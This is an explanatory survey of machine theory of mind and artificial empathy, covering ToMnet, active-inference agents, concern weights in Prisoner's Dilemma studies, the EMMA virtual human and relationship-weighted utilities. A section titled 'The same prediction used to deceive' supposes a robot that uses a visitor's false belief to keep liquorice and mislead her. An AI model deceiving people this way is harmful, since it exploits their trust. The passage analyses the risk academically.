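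This is impressive for a system with no built-in concept of belief, but predicting what someone will do is not enough to help them. A robot that could predict only that the visitor would go to the left cupboard might clear her path to it. Rabinowitz and colleagues also trained a version that predicts beliefs, but they needed the agents' own reports of their beliefs as training data, which people rarely supply in that form. *A Review on Machine Theory of Mind* (2023) adds that ToMnet needs a lot of data. It also describes a successor, ToMnet+, which infers who is close to whom from agents' movements and uses this to predict where they will go with over 80% accuracy.

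ToMnet observes other agents but takes no actions in their world, so it has no utility function in which their outcomes could count. *A Computable Game-Theoretic Framework for Multi-Agent Theory of Mind* (2025) makes the related criticism that ToMnet modelled beliefs only for agents acting alone and did not use those beliefs to plan among several agents.

### What the other thinks of me

Planning among several agents is harder because each may be predicting the others. *Extending the Theory of Mind Framework to Embodied Artificial Agents* (Jach, 2024) sets out the usual terms. An agent with zero-order theory of mind predicts others only from their past behavior. First-order theory of mind has the form "I think that you think", and second-order has the form "I think that you think that I think". *Spontaneous High-Order Generalization in Neural Theory-of-Mind Networks* (2025) likewise defines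 the order of a question as the number of nested beliefs in it. A later section covers similar questions that researchers put to language models.

In game theory, *level-k* models build nested predictions from the bottom up. Suppose two delivery robots are heading towards each other and will block each other unless one takes the short aisle and the other the long one. A level-0 robot takes the short aisle. A level-1 robot expects this and takes the long aisle. A level-2 robot expects a level-1 robot and takes the short aisle. Robots one level apart pass safely, but two level-1 robots block each other in the long aisle, as do a level-2 and a level-0 robot in the short one. Reasoning more deeply than the other robot therefore helps only if the difference in levels is right. Some models fix the mix of levels in advance, while *A Computable Game-Theoretic Framework for Multi-Agent Theory of Mind*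 describes one that updates its estimate of the other agents' reasoning during play.

### Planning with separate beliefs

Active inference is a theory from neuroscience, dating from the mid-2000s, that researchers also use to build artificial agents. It treats perceiving and acting as parts of the same process. The agent has a model of how the world produces its observations, and it perceives by adjusting its beliefs until they explain those observations well. The model also contains the agent's preferences, expressed as probabilities, so that a preferred outcome is one to which the model gives a high probability. The agent then favours actions with a low *expected free energy*, which for a single step is

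G = average of −ln P(outcome) − expected information gain

where P(outcome) is the probability that the agent's preferences give to an outcome. If they give 0.9 to finding an apple and 0.1 to finding nothing, an apple contributes 0.11 and nothing contributes 2.30. A place with a certain apple scores 0.11. A place with an even chance of one scores 1.20, less at most 0.69 for what the agent would learn by looking, so the agent goes for the certain apple. As *Possible Principles for Aligned Structure Learning Agents* explains, active inference has no separate reward, but the logarithms of these probabilities can play the same role.

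Pitliya, Çatal and colleagues (2025), in *Theory of Mind Using Active Inference*, built an agent that keeps its own beliefs separate from those it attributes to another agent. It represents each agent's position and view of the world. The liquorice case requires this structure, which lets the robot believe the bag is on the right while recognising that the visitor believes it is on the left.

To plan, the agent first predicts what the other agent would do, given the other's beliefs and goals. For each likely action, it updates its own view of the world and scores its own possible actions. It then works out what both agents would observe, revises both sets of beliefs, and repeats the process for the next time step. These steps build a tree of possible futures, and the agent passes the scores back through the tree to choose its first action. The tree grows quickly, so the agent drops unlikely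 branches.

In one test, two agents started at opposite corners of a 3 × 3 grid and had to swap places. Without theory of mind, both took the shortest route through the centre, collided and got stuck. When one of them had theory of mind, it expected the other to use the centre and went around it. In a second test, both agents began with information that one corner held an apple. Without theory of mind, both went there and one got nothing. An agent with theory of mind left that apple to the other and found a different one.

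In the second result, the agent looked elsewhere because it expected to lose the race for the known apple, not out of generosity. Its score included only its own preferences, and it used the other agent's preferences only to predict that agent's moves. The evidence is limited to a few illustrative runs, in which the agent already had the other's goals and could always see where the other was. The other agent had no theory of mind in either test, so it remains unclear what happens when two agents with theory of mind try to make way for each other.

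### Why prediction is not concern

The collision test shows that prediction can be enough to make agents coordinate. In a social dilemma it may not be, and for the Prisoner's Dilemma the argument can be set out exactly:

1. In a single round, the agent chooses the action with the higher expected utility, given its estimate p of the probability that the other will cooperate.
2. Theory of mind can change p, but it changes nothing else in the calculation.
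3. If the agent puts zero weight on the other's outcome, its utility is just its own points.
4. With payoffs of 3, 0, 5 and 1, defecting earns the agent 1 + p more points than cooperating, which is a gain for every possible p.

So such an agent will defect however accurately it predicts the other's move. Deeper nesting doesn't change this, because an agent at level 1 or above defects whatever it expects the level below to do. Concern for the other agent can change the result because it changes the utility itself, which is why there was a weight in the previous section above which cooperation is better.

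Because of its premise about payoffs, the argument applies only to games like this one. In the warehouse, the better aisle depends on what the other robot does, so a self-interested robot has a reason to use a good prediction.

The premise that theory of mind changes only p is easier to dispute. Understanding someone's situation may lead a person to care more about them. An artificial agent could work this way, but only if its designer or its training had linked the weight to the estimate. The premise also assumes that the agent's choice doesn't affect what the other does, which is false once the two meet again.

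### When the game is repeated

A common strategy in repeated games is *tit-for-tat*, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move. An agent that defects against it gains 2 points in that round, but to restore cooperation it must then cooperate while tit-for-tat defects, so it gets 0 points instead of 3. If each round counts for more than two-thirds as much as the one before, a purely self-interested agent does best by always cooperating. The agent has to recognise that its partner reciprocates, so in this case theory of mind produces cooperation without concern for the partner.

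Agents that learn often fail to find this solution. *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games* (2026) cites several studies in which learning agents tended to end up defecting. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) found conditions in which self-interested agents learn to cooperate. Their agents played Prisoner's Dilemmas of 100 rounds. Each agent played half its games against another learner and half against simple opponents that chose at random, with fixed probabilities that depended on the previous round. The agents weren't told which opponent they faced, so they had to infer it from the moves.

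Agents trained this way learned to cooperate with each other. When the researchers told each agent at the start what kind of opponent it had, or trained the agents only against other learners, the agents learned to defect instead. In Weis and colleagues' explanation, an agent that has to identify many different opponents learns to adapt to each one during the game. That makes it vulnerable to *extortion*, in which one player rewards and punishes the other to make it cooperate on unfair terms. When the researchers froze one of these adaptive agents and trained a new agent against it, the new agent learned to extort it. When they then let two extorting agents learn against each other, each pushed the other towards cooperation, and both ended up cooperating.

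Repeated play therefore shows that cooperation does not require concern, but not that predicting another agent amounts to caring about it. The same kind of learner cooperated with a partner that could resist and exploited one that could not. An agent that gives weight to the other's outcome has a reason to cooperate with both partners.

### Varying prediction and concern separately

Albarracin and colleagues built an agent in which they could vary prediction and concern independently. Their study, in its version of August 2026, uses active inference, but in these experiments the scores that drive the choices come directly from the points in the Prisoner's Dilemma. For each action, the agent adds up

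G = (1 − λ) · G_self + λ · G_other + G_information

where G_self and G_other are the expected points of the agent and its partner with the sign reversed, and lower totals are better. The last term rewards actions that would reveal more about how much the partner cares.

The agent predicts its partner by comparing many candidate descriptions of it. Each gives the partner a general tendency to cooperate α, a tendency to reciprocate ρ, a consistency β and a level of concern λ_j. The predicted probability that the partner cooperates is

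1 / (1 + e^(−z)), with z = β · (α + ρ · f + 5λ_j − p − 1)

Here f is +1 if the agent cooperated in the previous round and −1 if it defected, and p is how likely the partner thinks the agent is to cooperate. For a candidate with α = 0, ρ = 1, β = 2, λ_j = 0.3 and p = 0.5, the concern terms cancel, and the candidate cooperates with probability 0.88 after cooperation and 0.12 after defection. A candidate with ρ = 0 cooperates half the time in both cases. If the real partner answers one cooperation with cooperation and one defection with defection, the odds of the reciprocating candidate over the other roughly triple. Albarracin and colleagues call this process *opponent inversion*. While the candidates' predictions still differ, the agent relies more on a simpler prediction based on the history of play and the partner's payoffs.

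In the main experiment, two agents with the same λ played 100 rounds. The table gives the share of rounds in which both cooperated, averaged over 20 random seeds.

| λ of both agents | With opponent inversion | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 20% | 2% |
| 0.4 | 53% | 29% |
| 0.5 | 83% | 83% |
| 0.7 | 99% | 100% |

Mutual cooperation passes 50% at about λ = 0.4 and 80% by λ = 0.5. It rises gradually because the agents choose with some randomness. At λ = 0.5, an agent that expects its partner to cooperate 91% of the time gains 5 × 0.5 − 0.91 − 1 = 0.59 from cooperating. With the consistency used here (β = 4), it cooperates in about 91% of rounds, so two such agents both cooperate in about 83%, as in the simulation.

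Inference made a difference only near the threshold. An agent with λ = 0.3 does better by cooperating only if it expects the other agent to defect, so opponent inversion may have raised cooperation simply by making the agents expect more defection from each other.

Another part of the study supports this reading. The researchers fixed the partner's λ at 0.7, so that it nearly always cooperated, and gave the other agent a λ of 0.2 without opponent inversion. Both cooperated in 49% of rounds in one set of 30-seed runs, but in only 1.8% in a separate comparison of what looks like the same pairing. The formula gives 50% if the agent wrongly expects its partner to defect and 1.8% if it correctly expects cooperation, so the two sets of runs probably differed in what the agent expected.

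### Good predictions without concern

The most direct test compared three kinds of agent over 25 seeds. The first had no opponent inversion and no concern for the other agent (λ = 0), the second had inversion but no concern, and the third had both (λ = 0.6). Pairs of the first kind defected in every round. Pairs that could infer but had no concern both defected in 96% of rounds and almost never both cooperated. Pairs with concern both cooperated in 95% of rounds.

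When a self-interested agent with inference was paired with one without it, the agent with inference earned 0.12 points less per round, probably because it sometimes cooperated to learn more about its partner.

These results agree with the argument for a single round, but they don't settle the objection from repeated play, because all the agents compared looked only one round ahead. A partner's possible gratitude or revenge in later rounds could not affect their choices, however well they predicted the partner.

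Albarracin and colleagues tested longer planning separately, with λ = 0.3, 60 rounds and 10 seeds. Against tit-for-tat, an agent that looked one round ahead cooperated 47% of the time and scored about 2.4 points on average. One that looked two rounds ahead cooperated 95% of the time and scored about 2.9. Defecting against a cooperator has a utility of 0.7 × 5 = 3.5 and cooperating has a utility of 3, so the agent that looks one round ahead defects. Tit-for-tat then defects, and against a defector the agent prefers to cooperate, so it alternates between defecting and cooperating. Over two rounds, the best plan that starts with cooperation is worth 6.5 and the best that starts with defection is worth 5.

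For an agent with λ = 0, the same sum is 8 for the best plan that starts with cooperation and 6 for the best plan that starts with defection. A self-interested agent that recognised tit-for-tat and looked two rounds ahead should therefore cooperate too. Albarracin and colleagues accept that patient self-interest may produce some of the cooperation that λ produces in their model.

Planning further ahead did not help with every partner. When an agent that planned three rounds ahead played a partner with the same λ of 0.4 that planned only one, mutual cooperation fell from 53% to 46%. Such partners hardly responded to what the agent had just done, so cooperating now did little to increase their cooperation later. At λ = 0.5 and above, planning further ahead made almost no difference.

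### Exploitation of unconditional concern

An agent whose concern doesn't depend on its partner's behaviour is easy to exploit. When an agent with λ = 0.6 played one with λ = 0, the first cooperated and the second defected in almost every round. The second agent scored 5 points more per round, the largest gap possible in this game.

In a further test against a partner that always defected, the agent with λ = 0.6 predicted the defections almost perfectly but still cooperated, earning nothing while its partner earned 5 points a round. Better theory of mind cannot protect the agent, because its design does not let what it learns about a partner change how much it cares about that partner.

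Whether this counts as a failure depends on the point of view. The exploited agent gets what it values, since with λ = 0.6 it rates the outcome at 3 and mutual defection at 1. The pair also earns a total of 5 points a round, compared with 2 when both defect. But the exploited agent gets none of those points, and if agents needed points to survive, or if designers copied the agents that scored best, this kind of concern would tend to disappear. One advantage of unconditional concern is that two agents with λ = 0.7 quickly went back to cooperating after one of them defected by chance, whereas two tit-for-tat players can keep retaliating for a long time.

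A natural remedy is to let λ depend on what the agent infers about its partner. Albarracin and colleagues propose this but did not test it in this study. The Bayesian Reciprocator, described in a later section, takes this approach.

The study covers a single game between two agents, in which some motives are hard to distinguish. For example, agents that wanted their partner to lose points behaved almost exactly like indifferent agents, because both defected. The agents also knew their partners' exact payoffs, so they did not have to work out what a partner valued. Since the researchers set the value of λ and it does not come from shared emotion, the results show how concern affects an agent's behavior, but not how an agent might acquire it.

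### The same prediction used to deceive

A robot that wanted the liquorice for itself could predict as accurately as a helpful one that the visitor's false belief will lead her to the left cupboard, and it would leave the bag where it is. If the liquorice is worth 2 to the robot and 5 to her, the robot hands it over only if it gives her outcome a weight above 0.4, compared with 1 for its own. A robot with second-order theory of mind could also unlock the left cupboard for her, so that she thinks the robot wants to help but doesn't know where the liquorice is, and stops looking.

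Jach's review lists deception among the uses of theory of mind in multi-agent systems, along with negotiation, poker and robot soccer. Albarracin and colleagues compare an agent that predicts others well but has no concern for them to what psychologists call "dark" empathy, in which a person understands others well and uses this to manipulate them. Their agents did not lie, since they could communicate only through their moves. But the agent with opponent inversion and λ = 0 took 5 points a round from its empathic partner, the same as the agent without opponent inversion. In this game, an agent that always defects gains nothing from a better model of its victim. A better model helps the exploiter much more when the victim can walk away or, like the frozen agents of Weis and colleagues, adapt.

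## Weights set by known relationships

The agents with a fixed λ gave the same weight to a partner that always defected as to one that always cooperated. People care more about a sister than about a stranger, and *relationship-dependent weighting* builds a similar difference into an artificial agent. In the simplest version, a designer specifies how the agent is related to each of the others, and that relationship sets the weight. The next section covers weights that change with how the others behave.

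### Virtual characters that feel more for those they like

According to De Vignemont and Singer, a person who shared every emotion they noticed would live in "permanent emotional turmoil". *Empathy in Virtual Agents and Robots* (Paiva, Leite and colleagues, 2017) surveys the factors that psychologists think prevent this, including the strength of the other person's emotion, the observer's mood, and aspects of their relationship such as liking, familiarity and similarity.

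In *Modeling Empathy for a Virtual Human*, Boukricha and Wachsmuth (2011) built these factors into EMMA, an animated character that reacts to the emotions of another character, MAX. The model represents an emotion as a point in a three-dimensional space of pleasure, arousal and dominance (roughly, how much in control someone feels).

EMMA first reads MAX's face by working out which of its own facial movements would produce the same expression. To link these movements to emotions, the researchers had 353 people rate 3,517 random expressions on EMMA's face. This is self-reference applied to faces. If MAX's emotion is strong or has changed suddenly, EMMA combines it with its own:

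new emotion = own emotion + m · (MAX's emotion − own emotion)

Here m is a weighted average of relationship factors such as liking and familiarity, each between 0 and 1. In an invented example, EMMA's pleasure is 0.8 after a compliment and MAX's is −0.5 after an insult. EMMA's liking for MAX is 0.8, its familiarity with MAX is 0.2, and liking counts twice as much as familiarity. Then m is 0.6, so EMMA's pleasure moves 60% of the way to MAX's, dropping to 0.8 − 0.6 × 1.3 = 0.02. With m = 1 it would drop to −0.5.

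EMMA shows the new emotion only if it is close enough to MAX's to suit the situation. In one of Boukricha and Wachsmuth's examples, EMMA is happy and MAX is annoyed. The mixture is surprise, so EMMA doesn't show it. Later, EMMA's mood is neutral and MAX is angry. The mixture is annoyance, which is close to anger, so EMMA shows it in its face and voice. EMMA's mood changes during a conversation, but its liking for MAX and familiarity with MAX are constants.

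*A Process Model of Empathy for Virtual Agents* (Rodrigues, Mascarenhas and colleagues, 2015) also scales an emotion by the relationship. *Empathy and its Modulation in a Virtual Human* (Boukricha, Wachsmuth and colleagues, 2013) describes the steps in an earlier version of that model. When something happens to another character, the agent recognises the character's displayed emotion and separately works out what it would feel in the same situation. It combines the two into an empathic emotion and then acts in a way that fits the situation. The strength of the empathic emotion increases with the average of the agent's liking for the character and the "similarity", which measures how well the displayed emotion matches the imagined one. The agent's mood and personality also affect it.

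Oddly, this use of similarity gives a friend less empathy when the agent has different tastes, even if the friend is just as upset. Suppose a friend whom the agent likes at 0.8 is distraught at losing an old coat. If the agent would be just as upset, similarity is 1 and the average of liking and similarity is 0.9. If the agent would hardly care, similarity might be 0.2 and the average 0.5.

Neither model covers dislike, since Boukricha and colleagues consider only liking from neutral upwards. *Concepts and Evaluation of Psychological Models of Empathy*, by Enz, Zoll and colleagues, draws on a theory of emotions that does cover it. In that theory, a person may respond to someone's misfortune with pity or gloating, and to their good fortune with happiness for them or resentment. Gloating and resentment correspond to a negative weight.

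### What viewers noticed

Boukricha and colleagues tested whether people could see EMMA's relationship with MAX in her behaviour. They recorded three versions of each of 24 short conversations in which a woman called Lisa complimented EMMA and then insulted MAX. EMMA always replied with a rebuke, such as telling Lisa that she was being nasty to MAX. EMMA's liking for MAX was set at 0, 0.5 or 1 in the three versions, which changed only her face and tone of voice. Thirty people each watched 24 of the videos and gave ratings from −3 to +3.

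| EMMA's liking for MAX | Mood in face | Mood in voice | Feeling with MAX | Relationship with MAX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.88 | 0.52 | 0.46 | 0.33 |
| 0.5 | −0.44 | −0.55 | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| 1 | −1.55 | −1.59 | 1.61 | 1.44 |

The viewers rated EMMA as more empathic, and closer to MAX, the more its expression resembled MAX's anger. All the differences were statistically significant. Even when EMMA had no liking for MAX, the empathy ratings were slightly positive, perhaps because EMMA still took MAX's side in words.

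Rodrigues and colleagues had 77 people evaluate a social scene with a small group of characters, and found that the empathy model significantly changed how viewers perceived and described the interactions. In a study of the earlier version with four characters, viewers saw more empathy and affection between the characters when the model was on.

These studies show that viewers can read a relationship from a character's emotional display, but not that the relationship affects what the character would give up, since EMMA loses nothing by looking annoyed on MAX's behalf. The models are therefore mainly about affective empathy. For a relationship to influence choices that require the agent to give something up, it has to be part of the agent's utility function.

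### Weights from general principles

Kleiman-Weiner, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2017), in *Learning a commonsense moral theory*, put relationships into the utility function. Their model is meant to explain how children learn whose interests count and by how much, but they also suggest it as a way for machines to learn human values. An agent's utility is

U_i = (1 − γ) · R_i + γ · Σ α_ij · R_j (summing over every other agent j)

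R is each agent's welfare, γ is the agent's overall concern for others (not the discount factor of earlier sections), and α_ij is how much agent i values agent j in particular. In the general form used earlier, w_ij = γ · α_ij / (1 − γ).

The agent doesn't store a separate α for everyone it might meet. It has six principles, each with a weight, and the weights sum to 1. One principle is to value oneself, and its weight equals 1 − γ. The others are to value kin, members of one's group, all people, those with whom one has a reciprocal relationship, and fellow members of a wider cooperative community. Then

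α_ij = φ_ij + the weights of all the principles that apply to j

where φ_ij stands for any feeling about j that the principles do not cover.

Suppose a woman puts 0.4 on herself, 0.3 on kin, 0.15 on her group, 0.05 on all people and 0.05 on each of the two kinds of reciprocity. Her γ is 0.6. If she has no reciprocal ties or special feelings, she values three people like this:

| Person | Principles that apply | α | Weight relative to her own welfare |
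|---|---|---|---|
| Her sister | kin, group, all people | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| A colleague | group, all people | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| A stranger | all people | 0.05 | 0.075 |

She would give up 1 point if her sister gained more than 1.3, a colleague more than 3.3, or a stranger more than 13.3. If she discovers a cousin she has never met, the model already has a weight for that cousin. The principles also reduce what has to be learned in a society of 20 people from 380 values of α to six weights for each person.

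### Inferring another person's weights

A learner can infer these weights from choices, using the same Bayesian reasoning it uses to infer tastes. Suppose the woman gives up 2 points so that her sister gains 4. She may value kin, her group, everyone, or only this sister. She then refuses to give up 2 points so that a colleague gains 8. If she always takes the option she prefers, her sister has a weight above 0.5 and the colleague a weight below 0.25. The difference must come from something that applies to the sister but not the colleague, perhaps kinship, a history of mutual help or a particular fondness. Seeing how she treats her brother would help to distinguish these explanations.

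The learner also assumes that people in the same group have similar weights, so each person's choices are evidence about the others' weights. It estimates the group's average and the individuals' weights together. The learner is given the kin and group relationships but has to infer the reciprocal ones.

Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues tested this in a simulated society of 20 agents in two groups. In some choices, an agent could give up some of its own reward to benefit another. In the rest, it decided which of two others would receive something. The learner mostly saw its own kin and group, and it soon inferred their weights fairly accurately but remained quite unsure about the other group. It also identified the wider cooperative community quickly, because each agent is either in it or not. It learned reciprocal ties between pairs more slowly and made more mistakes about them.

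The learner saw 500, 1,000 or 2,000 choices, so even the smallest set averaged 25 per agent. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues still describe this as learning from sparse observations, and each choice did differ from the others. The agents chose exactly as the learner's model assumed. The simulations show that a learner could recover the weights under good conditions, but no children or adults took part.

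### Changing one's own weights

A learner that knows other people's weights still has to choose its own. In the model it does this in two ways.

In *external alignment*, the learner moves its weights towards those of people it values. It tries to minimise

Σ α_i · Σ (own weight on principle p − person i's weight on p)²

where the first sum runs over people and the second over principles. For fixed values of α, the best choice is an average of other people's weights in which those the learner values more count for more. Suppose a child values her mother at 0.8 and her aunt at 0.2. If the mother puts 0.1 on all people and the aunt puts 0.6, the child settles on 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.2. Her new weights may lead her to value more people, whose weights then enter the average too. In the simulations, learners with a very strong attachment to a caregiver copied that caregiver, while those with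 a weak one ended up near the average of their group.

A learner may also admire someone outside the family. If it is strongly attached to a person with impartial values, it takes on those values. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues note that a demagogue can narrow people's concern in the same way.

Averaging cannot produce concern that nobody in the society already has. *Internal alignment* can, because it makes the learner's principles fit its feelings about particular people. The learner minimises

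Σ (α_i − the value that the principles alone give person i)²

Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues give the example of a father who treats gay people as outsiders and then discovers that his own child is gay. His principles now give the child less value than he feels. He can reduce the mismatch by putting less weight on the group principle and more on a principle that includes everyone. (He could also redraw the boundary of his group, or love his child less, but the model leaves these out.)

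The principle that gains weight depends on whom the learner comes to love. In the simulations, learners who became attached to someone in their own group shifted weight from kin to the group. Those who became attached to a cooperative outsider shifted weight to the wider cooperative community. If the outsider wasn't cooperative, only the principle of valuing all people applied, so its weight grew. Hatred had the reverse effect and narrowed the group of people that impartial learners valued.

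The simulated society began with most of its weight on kin and group. When 25% of each generation formed a new attachment to someone at random, impartial principles predominated after three generations, but when only 5% did, very little changed. If people mostly formed attachments to those they already dealt with, the shift took about ten generations even at the 25% rate. Without internal alignment, hardly anything changed, however many people formed new attachments.

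In a further simulation, people who were already impartial formed new attachments within their own groups and stayed impartial. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues call this a possible "moral ratchet", since impartial principles already value the people in one's own group, so the new attachments create no mismatch to correct. But this simulation included only positive attachments, and their results for hatred suggest that enough of it could narrow a society's moral concern again.

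### Utilities that include each other

So far the woman values her sister's welfare, but not what her sister cares about. If her sister's main worry is a sick friend, the woman may want the friend to recover for her sister's sake. With a *recursive utility*, the woman's utility includes her sister's utility instead of her sister's reward, although her sister's utility may in turn include the woman's.

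Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues build such utilities in levels. At level 0 an agent values only its own welfare, and at level 1 it uses the formula above. At level 2 it applies the same formula to everyone's level-1 utilities, and so on. These are levels of concern for others, unlike those in the level-k models of the previous section, which are levels of prediction. Each added level can make an agent less self-interested, because the agent's own level-1 utility already includes others' welfare. For two agents with γ = 0.25 and α = 1, the weight that each puts on the other, relative to itself, is 0.33 at level 1, 0.6 at level 2 and 0.78 at level 3, and it approaches 1 as levels are added. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues suggest letting γ shrink from level to level, so that the higher levels matter less.

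Another approach is to keep each agent's reward fixed and look for utilities that are consistent with each other:

u₁ = r₁ + a · u₂
u₂ = r₂ + b · u₁

Suppose a = b = 0.5, agent 1 has just received a reward of 1, and agent 2 has received nothing. Agent 1's reward gives agent 2 a utility of 0.5. This pleases agent 1, whose utility rises by 0.25, which pleases agent 2 by another 0.125, and so on. Each full loop adds a quarter as much as the last, so agent 1's utility is 1 + 1/4 + 1/16 + … = 4/3 and agent 2's is half of that, 2/3. Substituting one equation into the other gives the same result for any values:

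u₁ = (r₁ + a · r₂) / (1 − ab)
u₂ = (r₂ + b · r₁) / (1 − ab)

With two agents, dividing by 1 − ab changes the size of both utilities but not how either agent ranks its options. Agent 1 still trades its own reward against agent 2's at the rate a, as it would without recursion. With three agents, this form of recursion can change which option is best. If agent 1 puts a weight of 0.5 on agent 2's utility and agent 2 puts 0.5 on agent 3's, then u₁ = r₁ + 0.5 · r₂ + 0.25 · r₃, so agent 1 gives weight to agent 3's reward even though they have no direct tie.

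The formula fails when ab equals 1. Each loop then adds as much as the one before, so the total grows without limit. In the equations, u₁ cancels out and leaves 0 = r₁ + a · r₂, which is false for the rewards in this example. If ab is greater than 1, the equations have a solution again, but it makes no sense because a positive reward can make both agents worse off. With a = b = 2, agent 1's reward of 1 gives it a utility of −1/3 and agent 2 a utility of −2/3.

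A weight above 1 is not a problem in itself, because the effect of mutual concern depends on the product of the two weights. With a = 2 and b = 0.25, the product is 0.5 and the utilities are 2 and 0.5.

For many agents, the weights form a table A, in which row i lists how much agent i counts each of the others. The utilities are the sum of the rewards, the rewards passed on once, the rewards passed on twice, and so on:

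u = r + A·r + A²·r + … = (I − A)⁻¹ · r

where I is the identity matrix. With weights of zero or more, this sum settles down for every set of rewards exactly when the largest eigenvalue of A is below 1. That eigenvalue is the factor by which concern grows or shrinks, on average, with each further step through the network. For two agents it is √(ab), which gives the condition ab < 1 again. A simpler test is to add up each agent's weights on the others. If every total is below 1, the sum settles down, though it may also do so when some totals are higher. A weight of 0.5 that is safe between two agents therefore fails among three. If each puts 0.5 on both of the others, each total is 1, and concern never fades as it goes around.

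### Choosing for a network of people

*Empathetic Social Choice on Social Networks* (Salehi-Abari and Boutilier, 2014) uses such weights to make decisions for a group, such as which film a family should watch. Each person divides a total weight of 1 between their own preference and other people's satisfaction. In the *local* model, people care about their neighbours' own preferences. In the *global* model, they care about their neighbours' overall satisfaction, which depends on the neighbours' neighbours and so on. The system picks the option with the highest satisfaction summed across the group.

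The global model is recursive, but it is stable if everyone gives some weight to their own preference, because each person's weights on other people then add up to less than 1. Salehi-Abari and Boutilier illustrate the opposite case with two people who care only about each other. The two must be equally satisfied, but any level of satisfaction fits, because neither gives any weight to their own preference.

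In both models, the choice works like a vote in which some people's preferences count for more. One of their examples has four voters and three options:

| Voter | First choice | Weight if nobody cares about others | Weight in the local model | Weight in the global model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a | 1 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| 2 | a | 1 | 0.40 | 0.27 |
| 3 | b | 1 | 1.50 | 0.65 |
| 4 | c | 1 | 1.40 | 2.36 |

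If first choices decide the vote, a wins without empathy, b wins in the local model and c wins in the global model. Voters 1 and 2 care a lot about voter 3, who gives a weight of 0.6 to voter 4 and only 0.2 to themselves. In the local model, voters 1 and 2 consider only voter 3's own preference for b when they take voter 3 into account. In the global model, most of their concern for voter 3 goes towards voter 4's preference, because voter 3's satisfaction depends largely on voter 4 getting c.

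People don't have to know one another's preferences. They report their own and how much they care about each neighbour, and the system can then calculate everyone's satisfaction by starting with a guess and updating it in rounds. About 20 rounds were enough to identify the best option for 1,000 people when they put a quarter of their weight on themselves, but it took about 100 when they put only 5% on themselves, because people further away in the network then had more effect on each person's satisfaction.

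Salehi-Abari and Boutilier also measured how often ignoring empathy would lead to the wrong choice. In random networks of 1,000 people with five options and random preferences, it did so in 58% of cases if people followed the local model and 51% if they followed the global one. Confusing the two models changed the choice in only 12% of cases. With real rankings from voters in the 2002 Irish election, ignoring empathy changed the winner in 23% to 46% of cases, but the average loss of satisfaction was only 1% to 3% of the difference between the best and worst options. This test doesn't show how often empathy would change a real election, because Salehi-Abari and Boutilier made up the network and the weights.

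A 2019 journal version by Salehi-Abari, Boutilier and Larson extends the method to sharing out limited resources. *Empathic network learning for multi-expert emergency decision-making under incomplete and inconsistent information* (2025) builds on it for groups of experts who must agree on how to respond to an emergency.

### Sharing rewards along ties

In reinforcement learning, agents can pass rewards to one another through a network of ties. In the simplest case, SocialJax's reward exchange, all the other agents get equal shares of an agent's reward. A reward-sharing network instead sets a separate share for each tie.

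Suppose three warehouse robots work in a line. One picks items, one carries them and one packs them. The carrier passes 30% of its reward to the picker, and the packer passes 30% of its reward to the carrier. If sorting the items costs the picker 1 point but saves the carrier 4, the picker gets 0.3 × 4 = 1.2 points back, so a self-interested picker learns to sort. The robot that receives a share of the reward is therefore the one that learns to take account of the other.

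In the local model, the picker gets nothing if sorting helps the packer instead, because it has no tie to the packer. In the global model, the carrier also passes on 30% of what it receives, so the picker gets 9% of the packer's gain. Sorting is then worthwhile for the picker only if the packer gains more than 11 points. Sparse ties therefore suit work that benefits a neighbour. They are a poor fit for Clean Up, where a cleaner helps everyone but would get a share only from the few agents tied to it.

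Sharing also differs from empathetic voting in that it counts everyone's reward equally in the group's total. An agent cannot give away more than its whole reward, so the shares of each agent's reward add up to 1. In Salehi-Abari and Boutilier's models, the weights each person gives add up to 1, but the weights a person receives do not have to. A person whom many others care about therefore counts for more in the decision, while a person nobody else cares about counts only as much as they care about themselves.

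### Special obligations and impartial concern

Moral philosophers have long disputed whether it is right for some people to count more than others. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues begin with a passage by Thomas Nagel, who observes that, according to common sense, people should both give certain others special consideration and care about the general good. He expects the two to conflict.

The argument for impartial concern is that a stranger's pain is as bad for the stranger as a sister's is for the sister, so it seems arbitrary to let kinship decide who gets help. Psychologists have found that people feel more for friends and for their own group, which on this view is a weakness. Paiva and colleagues report that the psychologist Hoffman calls this tendency a bias.

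Defenders of special obligation reply that a relationship can be a reason in itself. A parent who would save their child only after checking that no stranger would benefit more seems to have misunderstood what being a parent involves. People also rely on commitments made to them, which they could hardly do if a promise could be broken whenever someone else had a slightly greater need.

An impartial thinker can accept much of this. Parents usually know what their own children need, so everyone may do better if each parent looks after their own. But this defence justifies partiality only where it produces better results overall. It wouldn't justify a parent getting their child a job that a stranger was better qualified for. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues point out that societies also differ on whether favouring relatives is corruption or a duty.

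For an artificial agent that serves one person among many, favoring the user and being impartial both have drawbacks. Suppose a household robot can book the last early appointment at a clinic. Its user would gain 3 points, and the stranger who would otherwise have got the appointment would lose 5. The robot will book it if it gives strangers less than 0.6 of the user's weight, so an impartial robot will not. Each such booking leaves people 2 points worse off in total, so if everyone has a robot that favors its user this much, the robots recreate a social dilemma on their users' behalf. But if only one person's robot is impartial, that person gives up appointments to others and gets none in return.

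The number of people affected also matters. The woman in the earlier example gives a stranger a weight of 0.075, so 14 strangers who each lose 1 point outweigh 1 point for her. A robot with the same weights whose actions slightly affect thousands of people could end up serving mostly them, even though it gives its user more than 13 times the weight of any one of them.

A designer could limit partiality by rules instead of weights. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues describe an extension in which an agent's utility falls when it breaks a moral rule, whatever the consequences. The robot could then favour its user in how it spends its time, but refuse to lie to the clinic for her. Roles can limit partiality too. In their example, a parent may usually put their own child first, but owes all the children equal care when supervising a school trip. Similarly, a robot that books appointments for one person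 could reasonably have different weights from one that runs the clinic's waiting list.

The designer must also avoid counting relationships twice. Suppose the robot adopts its user's utility, in which her sister's welfare has a weight of 0.75, and then adds its own weight of 0.5 for the sister's welfare. The sister's welfare now has a weight of 1.25 and the user's has a weight of 1, so the robot favors the sister, which neither the user nor the designer intended.

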